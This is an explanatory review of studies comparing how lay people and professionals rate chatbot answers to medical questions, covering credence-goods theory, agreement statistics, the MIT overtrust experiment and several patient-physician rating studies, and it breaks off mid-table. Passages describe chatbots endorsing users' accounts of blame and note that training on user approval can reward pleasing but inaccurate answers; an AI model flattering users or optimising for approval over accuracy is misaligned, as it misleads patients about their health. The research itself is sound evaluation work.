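# Lay and expert ratings of AI-generated medical and legal answers

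## What is being compared when lay people and professionals rate the same answer?

Researchers have two main ways to assess how well chatbots such as ChatGPT answer medical and legal questions. They can ask lay raters, who are patients, clients or paid survey participants without professional training in the field, or expert raters, who are physicians, lawyers and other professionals judging answers in their own field. The two groups may score the same answer differently, which matters because lay ratings are cheaper and easier to collect than expert ratings.

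An invented example shows where lay and professional ratings can differ. A 58-year-old woman writes that her left calf has been sore and slightly swollen since she came home from a long flight four days ago, and she asks what to do. She gets two answers.

The first answer is five paragraphs long. It begins with sympathy, explains that muscle strain and fluid retention are common after hours of sitting, suggests rest, elevation, stretching and plenty of water, and ends by advising her to see a doctor if the leg is no better in two weeks. The second answer is three sentences long. It says that pain and swelling in one calf after a long flight can mean a blood clot in a deep vein, and that she should have the leg examined that day and call an ambulance if she becomes short of breath or has chest pain.

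She can judge well whether she understands each answer, whether its tone is kind and whether it seems to cover what she asked. The first answer probably does better on those points. Every general statement in it may be true, but it doesn't mention a clot or the urgency of checking for one. A reader who doesn't already know that swelling on one side calls for ruling out a clot won't notice the omission, and the five paragraphs will look complete to her.

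### Credence goods

Economists have studied this kind of ignorance for half a century. In 1970, Phillip Nelson distinguished goods whose quality buyers learn before purchase, such as clothes, from those whose quality they learn through use, such as wine. Darby and Karni (1973) added credence goods in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*. Buyers cannot judge the quality of these goods well even after receiving them. Car repairs and medical treatment are the standard examples. Chiu and Karni (2020) write in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* that customers can usually tell afterwards whether a service was sufficient to solve the problem, but not whether it was necessary.

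Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, describe how a seller may do too little, do too much, or charge for work he never did. A driver whose car runs again cannot tell whether the new engine was necessary. They cite a Swiss finding that the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. They also remark that a patient with a medical education may face no credence problem at all, which is the same distinction as the one between lay and expert raters.

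The theory needs some adjustment to fit a chatbot, because its sellers exploit the buyer's ignorance for profit, whereas a chatbot can give a bad answer without anyone gaining by it. Economists have begun to apply the model to AI all the same. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) uses the 2006 version as the starting point for its experiments on generative AI. The timing also differs, since a chatbot user can rate an answer as soon as she has read it, while the driver at least takes the car home before deciding whether he is satisfied. Waiting would not help her much, though. Most sore calves get better by themselves, so most people who followed the first answer would have good reason to be pleased with it.

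### What satisfaction measures

Health researchers faced the same difficulty with human doctors long before chatbots existed. *Chronic kidney-disease screening service quality* takes from Grönroos a common distinction between technical quality (the accuracy of diagnosis and procedures) and functional quality (how staff deliver the care). Most patients judge care by its functional quality alone because they find technical quality hard to assess.

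In several studies, patients' ratings of their care had little or no correlation with its technical quality. *Patients' global ratings of their health care* (2006) compared the overall ratings given by 236 vulnerable older Americans with indicators of technical quality for 22 conditions. Ratings were higher when communication was better, but had no significant association with technical quality. According to Fierce Healthcare's *The patient satisfaction trap*, these patients rated their care 8 out of 10 on average, while their records showed that they had received the recommended care 55 percent of the time. *Can patients assess the quality of health care?* (Coulter, 2006) reports a similar lack of correlation in British general practice. *Comparison of Perceived and Technical Healthcare Quality in Primary Health Facilities* found that technical quality in Ghanaian clinics had a correlation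 of −0.10 with clients' perceptions of quality and 0.46 with staff perceptions.

Patients can also rate a visit higher when they get the wrong treatment, though perhaps only slightly. In *Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice*, Kambam, Salehian and colleagues (2024) examined 47,695 rated video visits for colds and bronchitis, conditions for which they consider antibiotics never indicated. Patients gave five stars to 97.7 percent of the visits that ended with an antibiotic and 92.4 percent of those that ended with no prescription. The researchers doubt that the gap means much. Because nearly every visit got five stars, the ratings could hardly distinguish good care from bad.

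Patients' reports can still be informative. *Validation of the person-centred coordinated care experience questionnaire (P3CEQ)* cites research in which better patient experience was consistently associated with better safety and clinical effectiveness across many diseases and settings. The findings may conflict partly because patients are asked different kinds of questions. A patient can more reliably report an event, such as whether a nurse explained her medicines, than rate her care overall out of ten. For chatbot answers, it is sensible to start by assuming that satisfaction is a weak signal of accuracy, and that its strength varies with what the rater has to judge.

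### How the studies work

Researchers usually collect questions, get answers from a model and often from professionals, and show them to raters. In a blind rating, the rater doesn't know whether a person or an AI system wrote the answer. If the answers are labeled, the scores also reflect the rater's opinion of AI. In some studies raters score each answer on a scale, in others they choose between two answers, and in many they do both. Choosing is easier, but it doesn't show whether the rejected answer was nearly as good or was dangerous.

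Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education*, used a typical design with a model that is now old. In September 2023 they put 263 questions from a Chinese handbook on inflammatory bowel disease to GPT-3.5. Three specialists and three patients compared the model's answers with those in the book, in random order and without labels. Each rater picked a favourite and scored both answers from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness, empathy and overall quality. Of the 1,578 choices, 48.4 percent were for ChatGPT's answer. The blinding was imperfect, since two of the six raters said towards the end that they could tell the styles apart. The three specialists also co-wrote the paper.

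Real patients are scarce, so many researchers pay members of the public instead. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) recruited 94 American adults through Prolific, a site for paid research participants. Each participant read a stranger's Reddit post asking for support and three replies written by GPT-5.6: one by default, one when told to act as a close friend and one when told to act as a therapist. Two clinically trained raters judged a subset of the same replies. Other studies ask participants to imagine that they are the patient, which gives them the patient's point of view but not the symptoms, history or fear. Researchers can also choose answers for their faults, as a team at MIT did when it showed lay people medical answers of low accuracy.

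### Level, order and missed errors

Lay and expert raters can differ in three ways, and a single average can hide all of them. The tables below use invented scores on a scale from 1 to 5.

The mildest difference is one of level.

| Answer | Lay score | Expert score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| B | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| C | 3.5 | 2.5 |

Both groups rank A first and C last, but experts score each answer one point lower. A developer who wants to know which answer is best can ask either group. The choice of group matters for a hospital that accepts only answers scoring 4 or more, because lay raters would accept A and B while experts would reject all three.

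A difference of order does more damage.

| Answer | Lay score | Expert score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| B | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| C | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Average | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Lay and expert ratings can have the same average even when the answer lay raters like best is the one experts consider worst. Yan and colleagues found a weaker reversal in ratings of accuracy, where specialists scored the doctors' answers higher (P = .02) and patients scored ChatGPT's higher (P < .001). The specialists' result is uncertain because the paper corrected for multiple tests and, on that basis, discounted a difference in empathy with a similar P value (.03). Each group also had only three raters, so the result may not hold for patients and doctors in general. The reversal did not appear on the other measures. Both groups rated ChatGPT's answers as more complete, and neither group's ratings of overall quality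 differed significantly between ChatGPT and the doctors.

Lay people and professionals can still differ over a particular dangerous error, even when their ratings seem to match in level and order. Suppose that two of 100 answers contain an error that could seriously injure someone.

| Answers | Number | Lay average | Expert average | Flagged by lay raters | Flagged by experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
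| Without the fault | 98 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 3 | 0 |
| With the fault | 2 | 4.1 | 1.0 | 0 | 2 |
| All | 100 | 4.1 | 4.04 | 3 | 2 |

The overall averages differ by only 0.06 of a point, so they don't show that lay raters missed both dangerous answers.

Chi and colleagues looked for a subtler behaviour, which they call Endorse: agreeing with the user's account of what caused the trouble or who is to blame, sometimes with added emotion. Endorsement is not always a fault, since the user may be right. The AI endorsed more when instructed to act as a friend than as a therapist; for instance, it agreed with the user's causal account 13 percentage points more often. But lay raters found the replies about equally helpful, at 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist on a scale from 0 to 4. A moderate difference in behaviour may change a general score only slightly, which is a reason to ask raters about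 the behaviour directly.

### Measuring agreement and missed errors

An agreement statistic measures how far raters agree. The simplest is the percentage of cases in which they give the same verdict, but it misleads badly when one verdict is very common. *Are Patient Views about Antibiotics Related to Clinician Perceptions, Management and Outcome?* (Coenen, Francis and colleagues, 2013) gives an example from ordinary medicine, in which clinicians guessed whether patients with a cough were satisfied with the consultation, and the patients said whether they were.

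| | Clinician: satisfied | Clinician: not satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Patient: satisfied | 2,181 | 168 |
| Patient: not satisfied | 108 | 15 |

The two agreed in 2,196 of 2,472 cases, or 88.8 percent. But 95.0 percent of patients were satisfied and clinicians guessed "satisfied" 92.6 percent of the time, so guesses made at random in those proportions would have matched in 88.4 percent of cases. Cohen's kappa is the part of the possible improvement over chance that the raters achieved:

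kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.8883 − 0.8836) / (1 − 0.8836) ≈ 0.04

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. These clinicians identified only 15 of the 123 patients who were not satisfied.

Weighted kappa counts small disagreements on a scale as less serious than large ones. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters and allows for missing scores. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers; the rest comes from the raters' habits and from noise. It was 0.08 for Endorse among Chi and colleagues' lay raters, so you could learn almost nothing about a reply from one person's score. The two trained raters agreed more, but still not well, with a weighted kappa of 0.40 and a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.64. Their weighted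 kappa for soothing language was 0.80.

For dangerous errors, the more useful figures are the detection rate and specificity. The detection rate is the share of expert-confirmed faults that another rater also notices. Both trained raters had marked 30 instances of Endorse as present, and a majority of lay raters noticed 18 of them (60 percent). With so few instances, the true rate could plausibly lie between 42 and 75 percent. The lay raters used a checklist that asked about this behaviour, so people who only give a star rating may well notice less.

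Specificity is how often a rater leaves an answer unflagged when it doesn't have the fault. In the invented set of 100 answers, lay raters wrongly flagged three of the 98 sound ones, so their specificity was 95 / 98, or 97 percent. Chi and colleagues report 86 percent for Endorse. When the fault is rare, this specificity can produce far more false alarms than correct flags. If 20 of 1,000 answers are faulty, lay raters with a specificity of 86 percent and a detection rate of 60 percent would catch 12 faulty answers and raise about 137 false alarms.

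### Where user ratings go

Satisfaction-based feedback consists of ratings, thumbs-up clicks or preferences from users that developers use to evaluate or train a model. In evaluation, the version that wins more comparisons or earns the higher average rating counts as better. In training, developers commonly fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of replies, so that it predicts which reply people will prefer, and then adjust the chatbot until its replies score well on that prediction. Some methods skip the reward model and adjust the chatbot directly from the pairs. Either way, if lay people and professionals differ only in how high they rate answers overall, the difference largely disappears, because a choice between two replies records only which one was preferred. If they rank the replies differently, the training data reflects the users' ranking, including any case where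 users missed an error in the reply they found more pleasing. Medicine has a similar feedback loop. American health systems use patients' ratings in rankings, reimbursement and incentive pay, Kambam and colleagues note, and in surveys clinicians cite the fear of a poor rating as one reason for overprescribing antibiotics.

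## Do people rate wrong medical answers as highly as right ones?

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), by Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues at MIT, found that lay people rated low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as doctors' answers and were just as willing to follow them. *NEJM AI* published the study in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*.

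People accepted most of the inaccurate answers, but they probably rated them a little lower than the accurate ones. Some answers the study counts as inaccurate may have contained no error.

### How physicians sorted the answers

The researchers took 150 questions and the physicians' replies to them from HealthTap, a website where registered physicians answer the public's questions. They put the same questions to a version of GPT-3 that predates ChatGPT. Four general physicians from Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco then judged whether all the information in each AI answer was accurate. They could vote Yes, No (the answer includes inaccurate information) or Maybe (the information is debatable or depends heavily on the situation).

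An answer earned three points for each Yes vote, two for each Maybe and one for each No. Answers with at least 10 of 12 possible points formed the high-accuracy group (56 percent of the total), and the rest formed the low-accuracy group (44 percent).

| Votes | Points | Group |
|---|---|---|
| 4 Yes | 12 | High accuracy |
| 2 Yes, 2 Maybe | 10 | High accuracy |
| 3 Yes, 1 No | 10 | High accuracy by points |
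| 1 Yes, 3 Maybe | 9 | Low accuracy |
| 4 No | 4 | Low accuracy |

An answer with one Yes and three Maybes counted as low accuracy, although no physician had called it wrong. An answer that one physician called inaccurate could still earn enough points for the high-accuracy group, even though the paper's written rule excludes answers with any No votes from that group. The low-accuracy group can therefore include both answers that contain errors and answers that are only debatable, and a lay person who accepts a debatable answer hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

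The sorting also didn't account for omissions, because it used only the physicians' accuracy votes and not their separate scores for completeness. The long reply to the woman with the sore calf never mentions a blood clot, but it could have counted as highly accurate if each of its statements was true. The physicians also didn't rate how much harm an answer might do, so the paper's references to "potentially harmful" advice go beyond what the study measured. The physicians knew that AI had written the answers, which may have made them stricter.

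### Guessing the source and rating the answers

For the experiments with lay people, the researchers chose 30 doctors' replies, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy ones. They recruited about 100 people on Prolific for each of three experiments, and 294 in total passed the checks. Most were aged 18 to 49. Each person read ten questions, each with one answer drawn at random from the three sets.

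In the first experiment, 98 people guessed whether a doctor or an AI system had written each answer. They were right 50 percent of the time for doctors' replies, 53 percent for high-accuracy AI answers and 50 percent for low-accuracy ones, about the rate expected by chance. Yet their average confidence was close to 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

In the second experiment, 96 people rated the answers blind. They said whether each answer was valid, then scored several statements about it from 1 to 5.

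| Measure | Doctors | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ratings calling the answer valid | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would seek medical attention | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

Lay people rated the low-accuracy answers "not valid" 13 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for the high-accuracy answers and 19 percent for the doctors' replies. They therefore rarely rejected accurate answers, but they also caught very few inaccurate ones. This low detection rate is the best evidence of overtrust in the study, although it looks worse than it is because the low-accuracy group included debatable answers.

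### Accurate against inaccurate answers

In the paper's main text, high-accuracy AI answers scored significantly higher than doctors' replies for validity, trust and satisfaction, while low-accuracy AI answers did not differ significantly from them. Finding out whether people rate wrong answers as highly as right ones requires comparing the two groups of AI answers with each other, and that comparison is in the supplement. A P value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference, and researchers usually call a gap significant when the P value is below 0.05.

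| Measure | Doctors vs high-accuracy AI | Doctors vs low-accuracy AI | High- vs low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 0.011 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Trustworthy | 0.005 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 0.004 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

None of the three gaps between accurate and inaccurate AI answers was significant, but that doesn't show that the two were equal. The scores for low-accuracy answers lie about halfway between those for doctors and those for high-accuracy AI, and the experiment was too small to distinguish them reliably from either. The P values also include a correction for making three comparisons. Without it, the P value for the validity gap would be about 0.06. A rough calculation from the trust figures gives a plausible range for the true gap in trust of just below zero to just under half a point.

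The third experiment adds evidence for a small real difference. The researchers told each of 100 people that all the answers they would read came from a doctor, from AI, or from a doctor assisted by AI. They chose each person's label at random, so it often didn't match who had written the answer.

| Label shown | Trust, high-accuracy AI | Trust, low-accuracy AI | Satisfaction, high-accuracy AI | Satisfaction, low-accuracy AI |
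|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 4.55 | 4.09 | 4.23 | 3.61 |
| AI | 4.10 | 3.93 | 3.96 | 3.65 |
| Doctor assisted by AI | 4.10 | 4.01 | 3.91 | 3.68 |

The label mainly affected trust. People trusted the accurate AI answers more when they believed a doctor had written them, but the same label made no significant difference to their trust in the inaccurate ones (P = 0.49). Doctors' replies scored 4.15 for trust under the doctor label and 3.75 under the label that mentioned AI assistance. Telling people that a doctor had worked with AI did not raise their trust.

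Under every label, people rated the accurate AI answers higher on average than the inaccurate ones for trust and satisfaction. They also judged the accurate answers valid more often, in 95 to 96 percent of ratings, against 86 to 90 percent for the inaccurate ones. The tests in this experiment compare labels, so we can't tell from them whether the gaps between accurate and inaccurate answers are significant. But a second group of people also rated the accurate answers higher on all three measures, which would be surprising if lay people responded to both kinds of answer in the same way.

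It is less clear what the raters were responding to, because GPT-3 wrote only one answer to each question, so the accurate and inaccurate answers addressed different questions. The questions it got wrong may have been harder, and its answers to them may have been vaguer. A better-controlled experiment would give half the raters a correct answer to a question and the other half the same answer with an error inserted, keeping length and tone the same.

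### Doctors' forum posts as a standard

The doctors' replies in this study were not very hard to match. They were short posts on a public forum, averaging 47 words, and some were careless. When a football player asked how to tape his fingers, the doctor wrote a run-on paragraph with several misspellings, while GPT-3 wrote five tidy sentences. In the second experiment, people rated their understanding of the doctors' replies at 3.97, compared with 4.58 for accurate AI answers and 4.48 for inaccurate ones. These gaps are larger than any of the gaps in trust. The researchers found no significant differences in length, sentiment or a standard readability score, but these measures barely reflect spelling or whether each sentence follows from the one before.

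A clumsily written reply can still give better medical advice. One person asked whether lung reduction surgery would cure air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, explained that the air usually comes from a collapsed lung, and described the drainage tube that treats it. GPT-3 said the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to.

The high-accuracy AI answers also had an advantage over the doctors' replies, because physicians had already removed the weaker AI answers from that group and nobody had screened the doctors' replies in the same way. These scores don't show that people prefer AI advice to what their own doctor would tell them in a consultation.

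The results on what people would do next are even weaker. The participants had no symptoms, and the questions about following the advice began with "Imagine you are asking your doctor this question." Participants who agreed may have been thinking of their own doctors, whom they had good reason to trust. Willingness to follow the advice (P = 0.094) and to seek medical attention (P = 0.26) did not differ significantly between the three kinds of answer. The journal abstract, which appears on MIT Media Lab's page of the same title, nevertheless concludes that people would "incorrectly seek unnecessary medical attention" after reading low-accuracy answers. But the physicians had not judged whether each questioner needed medical attention, and some questioners may have been right to see a doctor.

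### Newer models

Shekar and colleagues argue that their findings should carry over to later models, because those models can also produce false information. This is reasonable, but a newer model's mistakes may be rarer or harder to notice. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on three models from 2025: ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the paper is about whether the reasoning a model gives is what led to its answer, but in one experiment the researchers showed the same medical answers to physicians and lay people.

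The researchers drew 30 posts at random from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice, and had each model write a concise answer to every post. Five physicians and ten lay people rated all 90 answers without knowing which model had written them. The physicians scored medical accuracy, completeness, logical consistency, potential harm and whether the answer conveyed the right degree of urgency. The lay raters scored how trustworthy the answer was, how easy it was to understand and how clearly it told them what to do.

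| Rating (1 to 5) | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Physicians: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Physicians: potential harm (lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Lay: trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Lay: clear steps to take | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Lay: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

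Lay people's trust ratings ranked the models in the same order as physicians' accuracy ratings, but the best and worst models were only 0.15 points apart for trust, compared with 0.54 for accuracy. The paper says the lay ratings differed little between models, which is true of trust but not of clear steps, where ChatGPT led Gemini by 0.71. The order reversed for ease of understanding. Lay people found Gemini's answers the easiest to follow, while physicians found them the least complete, perhaps because an answer that leaves more out is easier to read.

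A model's average is little help in judging whether people can tell its good answers from its bad ones, so the researchers calculated the correlation between lay trust and the physicians' rating across each model's 30 answers. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect positive linear relationship, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

| Correlation of lay trust with physicians' ratings of | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
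|---|---|---|---|
| Medical accuracy | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| Completeness | 0.08 | −0.02 | 0.22 |
| Logical consistency | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| Potential harm | −0.34 | −0.01 | −0.14 |

Lay people tended to trust Gemini's more accurate answers more, but their trust in ChatGPT's and Claude's answers had almost no relationship with accuracy. They also tended to trust the more logically consistent answers from ChatGPT and Gemini, which suggests that they can recognise a coherent argument, although a coherent answer can still be wrong. ChatGPT's more accurate answers tended to be harder to understand, with a correlation of −0.37 between the two ratings.

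With only 30 answers per model, these correlations are imprecise. The true correlation between trust and accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from −0.33 to 0.39 for ChatGPT and from 0.14 to 0.71 for Gemini. Because these ranges overlap, the data don't clearly show that people are better at judging Gemini's answers. The researchers tested 45 correlations and found eight that were significant, though chance alone would produce about two.

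Disagreement within each group lowers the correlations too. The intraclass correlation for the average of the panel was 0.49 for physicians and 0.50 for lay people, so about half of the variation in each panel's averages was noise. Two sets of scores with that much noise would have a correlation of only about 0.5 even if the underlying opinions matched perfectly:

highest expected correlation = √(0.49 × 0.50) ≈ 0.49

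This ceiling is approximate because the paper gives only one reliability figure for each panel. Gemini's 0.47 is close to the ceiling, so noise may have partly hidden strong agreement. The figures for ChatGPT and Claude are low even relative to the ceiling.

A more basic difficulty is that the two groups answered different questions. Lay raters were told to judge trustworthiness by whether an answer sounded reliable and believable. They were never asked whether it was correct, so one who gave a convincing but inaccurate answer a high score was following the instructions. Afolabi and colleagues consider the two groups generally aligned, but their data can only show how far answers that sounded trustworthy to lay people also seemed accurate to physicians.

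The lay raters also saw few plainly bad answers. The researchers hadn't selected any answers for their faults, and physicians flagged an invented fact in only one of 450 ratings. The lay raters were about 25 on average, and most of the physicians were still in specialist training. The experiment is a useful check on newer models, but it doesn't repeat the MIT comparison of answers that physicians had sorted by accuracy.

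### Answers to the public's own prompts

How much harm lay approval can do depends on how many wrong answers people receive. A week-long contest held by Pennsylvania State University in the autumn of 2024 gives a rough indication of this. *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (Mingole, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) reports that 34 students and staff submitted 212 answers that chatbots had given to their medical questions. Participants could ask about real or imagined symptoms, or pose as a medical professional with a case to solve. The four available models were ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 8B, all now old.

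One of nine board-certified physicians graded each answer. They scored validity and harm from 0 to 5, along with the quality of the information and the model's reasoning. The researchers counted an answer as accurate if it scored at least 3 for validity, and as not harmful if it scored 2 or less for harm.

| Model | Answers | Accurate | Not harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 26 | 84.6% | 80.8% |
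| ChatGPT-3.5 | 40 | 82.5% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 140 | 73.6% | 67.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6 | 50.0% | 66.7% |
| All | 212 | 76.2% | 67.3% |

The overall figure of 76 percent depends heavily on Gemini, which wrote two thirds of the answers, and on a lenient definition of accuracy that included answers scored 3, or "average". If the researchers had required a 4 or a 5, about 56 percent of the answers would have passed.

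At least eight of ChatGPT-3.5's 40 answers were both accurate and harmful by the study's definitions, since 33 counted as accurate but only 25 as not harmful. The median harm score was 1 for answers to people writing as patients and 3 for answers to people posing as medical professionals, although the median validity was 4 for both.

A poor answer can look harmless. For example, one of Gemini's weaker answers named a single illness as the most likely when several were equally possible, and advised the user to see a doctor. The physician gave it 2 for validity and 3 for harm.

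These percentages don't measure how often chatbots mislead the public in ordinary use. The contest attracted people with a strong interest in AI, and it paid prizes for the best answers and $1,000 for the submissions with the highest harm ratings, so entrants had a reason to look for extremes. No physicians answered the same questions, so the contest can't support the claim in Penn State's own account, *Calling Doctor GPT*, that the chatbots' error rate is roughly double that of human physicians.

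Entrants had to check each answer against at least one online source and report whether it was accurate or misleading. This requires far more care than giving a star rating. Comparing the entrants' judgments with the physicians' grades would show how well lay people can assess an answer when they have time and a search engine. Mingole and colleagues' main results cover only the physicians' grades.

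A rough calculation can still combine the contest with the MIT experiment. Suppose 24 of 100 answers are inaccurate, and lay people reject 13 percent of those and 5 percent of the accurate ones.

| Answers | Number | Rejected by lay raters | Accepted by lay raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 76 | 4 | 72 |
| Inaccurate | 24 | 3 | 21 |
| All | 100 | 7 | 93 |

Overall, 76 percent of the answers were accurate, compared with about 78 percent of those that lay people accepted. The two studies used different models and defined accuracy differently, so the exact numbers mean little. But on these assumptions, a developer who kept only the answers that users approved of would still keep 21 of the 24 inaccurate answers in every 100.

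## When do patients and physicians agree about chatbot answers?

Patients and physicians tend to agree when a chatbot's answers are clearly better than the professional answers they are compared with. When the answers are close in quality, the two groups often disagree, and sometimes patients rate the chatbot lower than physicians do. The evidence comes mainly from five studies in which both groups rated the same chatbot and professional answers. All five used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which are now old.

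The studies differ in where the questions and the professional answers came from. *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?* (Armbruster, Bussmann and colleagues, 2024) took questions from a German website where physicians answer the public. *User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication* (Schulz, Adämmer and colleagues, 2026) used one forum question that a physiotherapist had answered. Yan and colleagues used a handbook on bowel disease. *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used messages between cancer patients and their oncologists. *Clinical Performance and Communication Skills of ChatGPT Versus Physicians in Emergency Medicine* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) used typed consultations in which volunteers played the patients. The table also includes *Human vs. artificial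 intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025), in which physicians, but no lay raters, rated answers to questions about medicines.

| Study | Model | Raters | Task | Lay verdict | Expert verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armbruster and colleagues | GPT-4 (2023) | 64 patients, 15 physicians | 100 questions from a medical website | Chatbot more useful and empathetic | Chatbot more useful, empathetic and correct |
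| Schulz and colleagues | GPT-4 (survey in 2025) | 224 users, 3 physiotherapists | 1 forum question | Chatbot clearer and more empathetic | Chatbot more accurate and complete |
| Park and colleagues | GPT-4 (2023) | 12 simulated patients, 1 professor | 24 emergency consultations | Chatbot more reassuring, otherwise no clear difference | Chatbot more empathetic and thorough, no clear difference in accuracy |
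| Yan and colleagues | GPT-3.5 (2023) | 3 patients, 3 specialists | 263 handbook questions | Chatbot more complete and slightly more accurate | Chatbot more complete but slightly less accurate |
| Bai and colleagues, explanations | GPT-4 (2024) | 20 patients, 3 oncologists | 2,364 message records | Equal trust, doctors slightly more empathetic | Chatbot more complete and empathetic, with more errors |
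| Bai and colleagues, treatment decisions | GPT-4 (2024) | 20 patients, 3 oncologists | 1,893 message records | Doctors more trustworthy, complete and empathetic | Chatbot more empathetic, with slightly more errors |
| Krichevsky and colleagues | GPT-3.5 (2023) | 3 physicians | 70 questions about medicines | No lay raters | Physicians' answers far better |

### When both groups prefer the chatbot

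Armbruster and colleagues gave GPT-4 questions from five specialties, including general surgery and pediatrics, and asked it to write as if it were a physician. Three specialists in the relevant field and about 20 patients rated each answer blind, from 1 to 5, whether it came from GPT-4 or from a physician on the website.

| Measure | Raters | ChatGPT | Website physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | Patients | 4.18 | 2.70 |
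| Empathy | Specialists | 4.49 | 3.07 |
| Usefulness | Patients | 4.04 | 2.98 |
| Correctness | Specialists | 4.51 | 3.55 |

Specialists also found ChatGPT's answers more useful. They marked about 5 percent of them as potentially harmful, compared with 16.6 percent of the website physicians' answers. Patients who preferred ChatGPT therefore preferred, on average, the more correct and less dangerous source. But nobody asked them about correctness, so their preference doesn't show that they recognised it. They may have liked the tone and detail, which on this website happened to coincide with better medical advice.

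Patients and specialists disagreed about the weakest of ChatGPT's answers. Of the 100 answers, 16 were marked as potentially harmful by at least one specialist. Specialists rated the usefulness of those 16 at 3.93 on average and the others at 4.59, while patients rated both sets about equally. Armbruster and colleagues call this alarming, and it fits the earlier finding by Shekar and colleagues that lay people seldom reject inaccurate answers.

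But the specialists disagreed with one another too. For 15 of the 16 answers, only one of the three specialists saw a potential for harm. The drop in their average usefulness score could come entirely from that one person scoring the answer about two points lower:

0.66 × 3 ≈ 2

The other two specialists might have liked the answer as much as the patients did. Some of the objections required detailed knowledge, such as knowing that gallstones larger than 3 centimetres are more likely to lead to cancer. So the result shows that patients missed problems that one specialist in three noticed, which are much harder to spot than an error any physician would catch.

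The physiotherapy survey found an even stronger preference for AI, but it is weaker evidence. Schulz and colleagues had 224 people in Germany read a physiotherapist's reply and then ChatGPT's. On a scale from 1 to 5, the median empathy score was 2.6 for the physiotherapist and 4.4 for ChatGPT, and the median scores for ease of understanding were 3.1 and 4.4. Three other physiotherapists rated ChatGPT's reply higher for clinical accuracy and much higher for content coverage, with a median of 5 against 2.

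The physiotherapist had written about 55 words recommending a back-care programme. ChatGPT wrote about 290 words, with numbered sections and instructions for particular exercises. Comparing one brief reply with one thorough reply can't show that chatbots generally give better advice than physiotherapists. Everyone also read the human reply first, which may have affected the ratings. Of the participants, 37 percent had a degree in a health-related field, so many were not lay raters in the usual sense, although Schulz and colleagues found no significant link between a health background and a preference for ChatGPT. The users and the physiotherapists preferred the same reply, but they were mostly judging different things, and the users never judged accuracy.

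Park and colleagues tested whole conversations instead of single answers. Each of 12 volunteers played a patient with one of four conditions, such as malaria or an acute asthma attack, and had one typed consultation with GPT-4 and one with a doctor. A moderator relayed the messages and slowed GPT-4's replies to a human pace. Afterwards, the volunteers rated GPT-4 and the doctors about equally human.

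| Rating (1 to 5) | ChatGPT | Doctors | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor: taking the patient's history | 3.91 | 2.67 | <0.001 |
| Professor: clinical accuracy | 3.75 | 3.33 | 0.25 |
| Professor: empathy | 4.50 | 1.75 | <0.001 |
| Volunteers: reduced my worries | 4.33 | 3.58 | 0.04 |
| Volunteers: credible | 4.42 | 3.92 | 0.10 |
| Volunteers: easy to understand | 4.67 | 4.50 | 0.43 |

The professor and the volunteers both leaned toward the chatbot, but the volunteers didn't share the professor's poor opinion of the doctors. The volunteers' ratings differed significantly only on reducing worries, and with several survey questions, one such result could be chance. The moderator also corrected the doctors' typing and sometimes split up their messages, which Park and colleagues think may have made the doctors seem less attentive to the patient. Only one professor graded the transcripts,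 so we can't tell whether another would have been as harsh.

### Three physicians who rejected the chatbot

Krichevsky and colleagues report the clearest result against a chatbot, but their study doesn't show that patients and physicians agree, because all three raters were physicians who also co-wrote the paper. The questions were also professional ones, 68 from physicians and two from medical students, who had sent them to the drug information centre of Hannover Medical School. Nearly all were about a particular patient.

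| Rater's experience | Preferred the centre's answer | Found an error in ChatGPT's answer | Found an error in the centre's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 69 of 70 | 32 of 70 | 4 of 70 |
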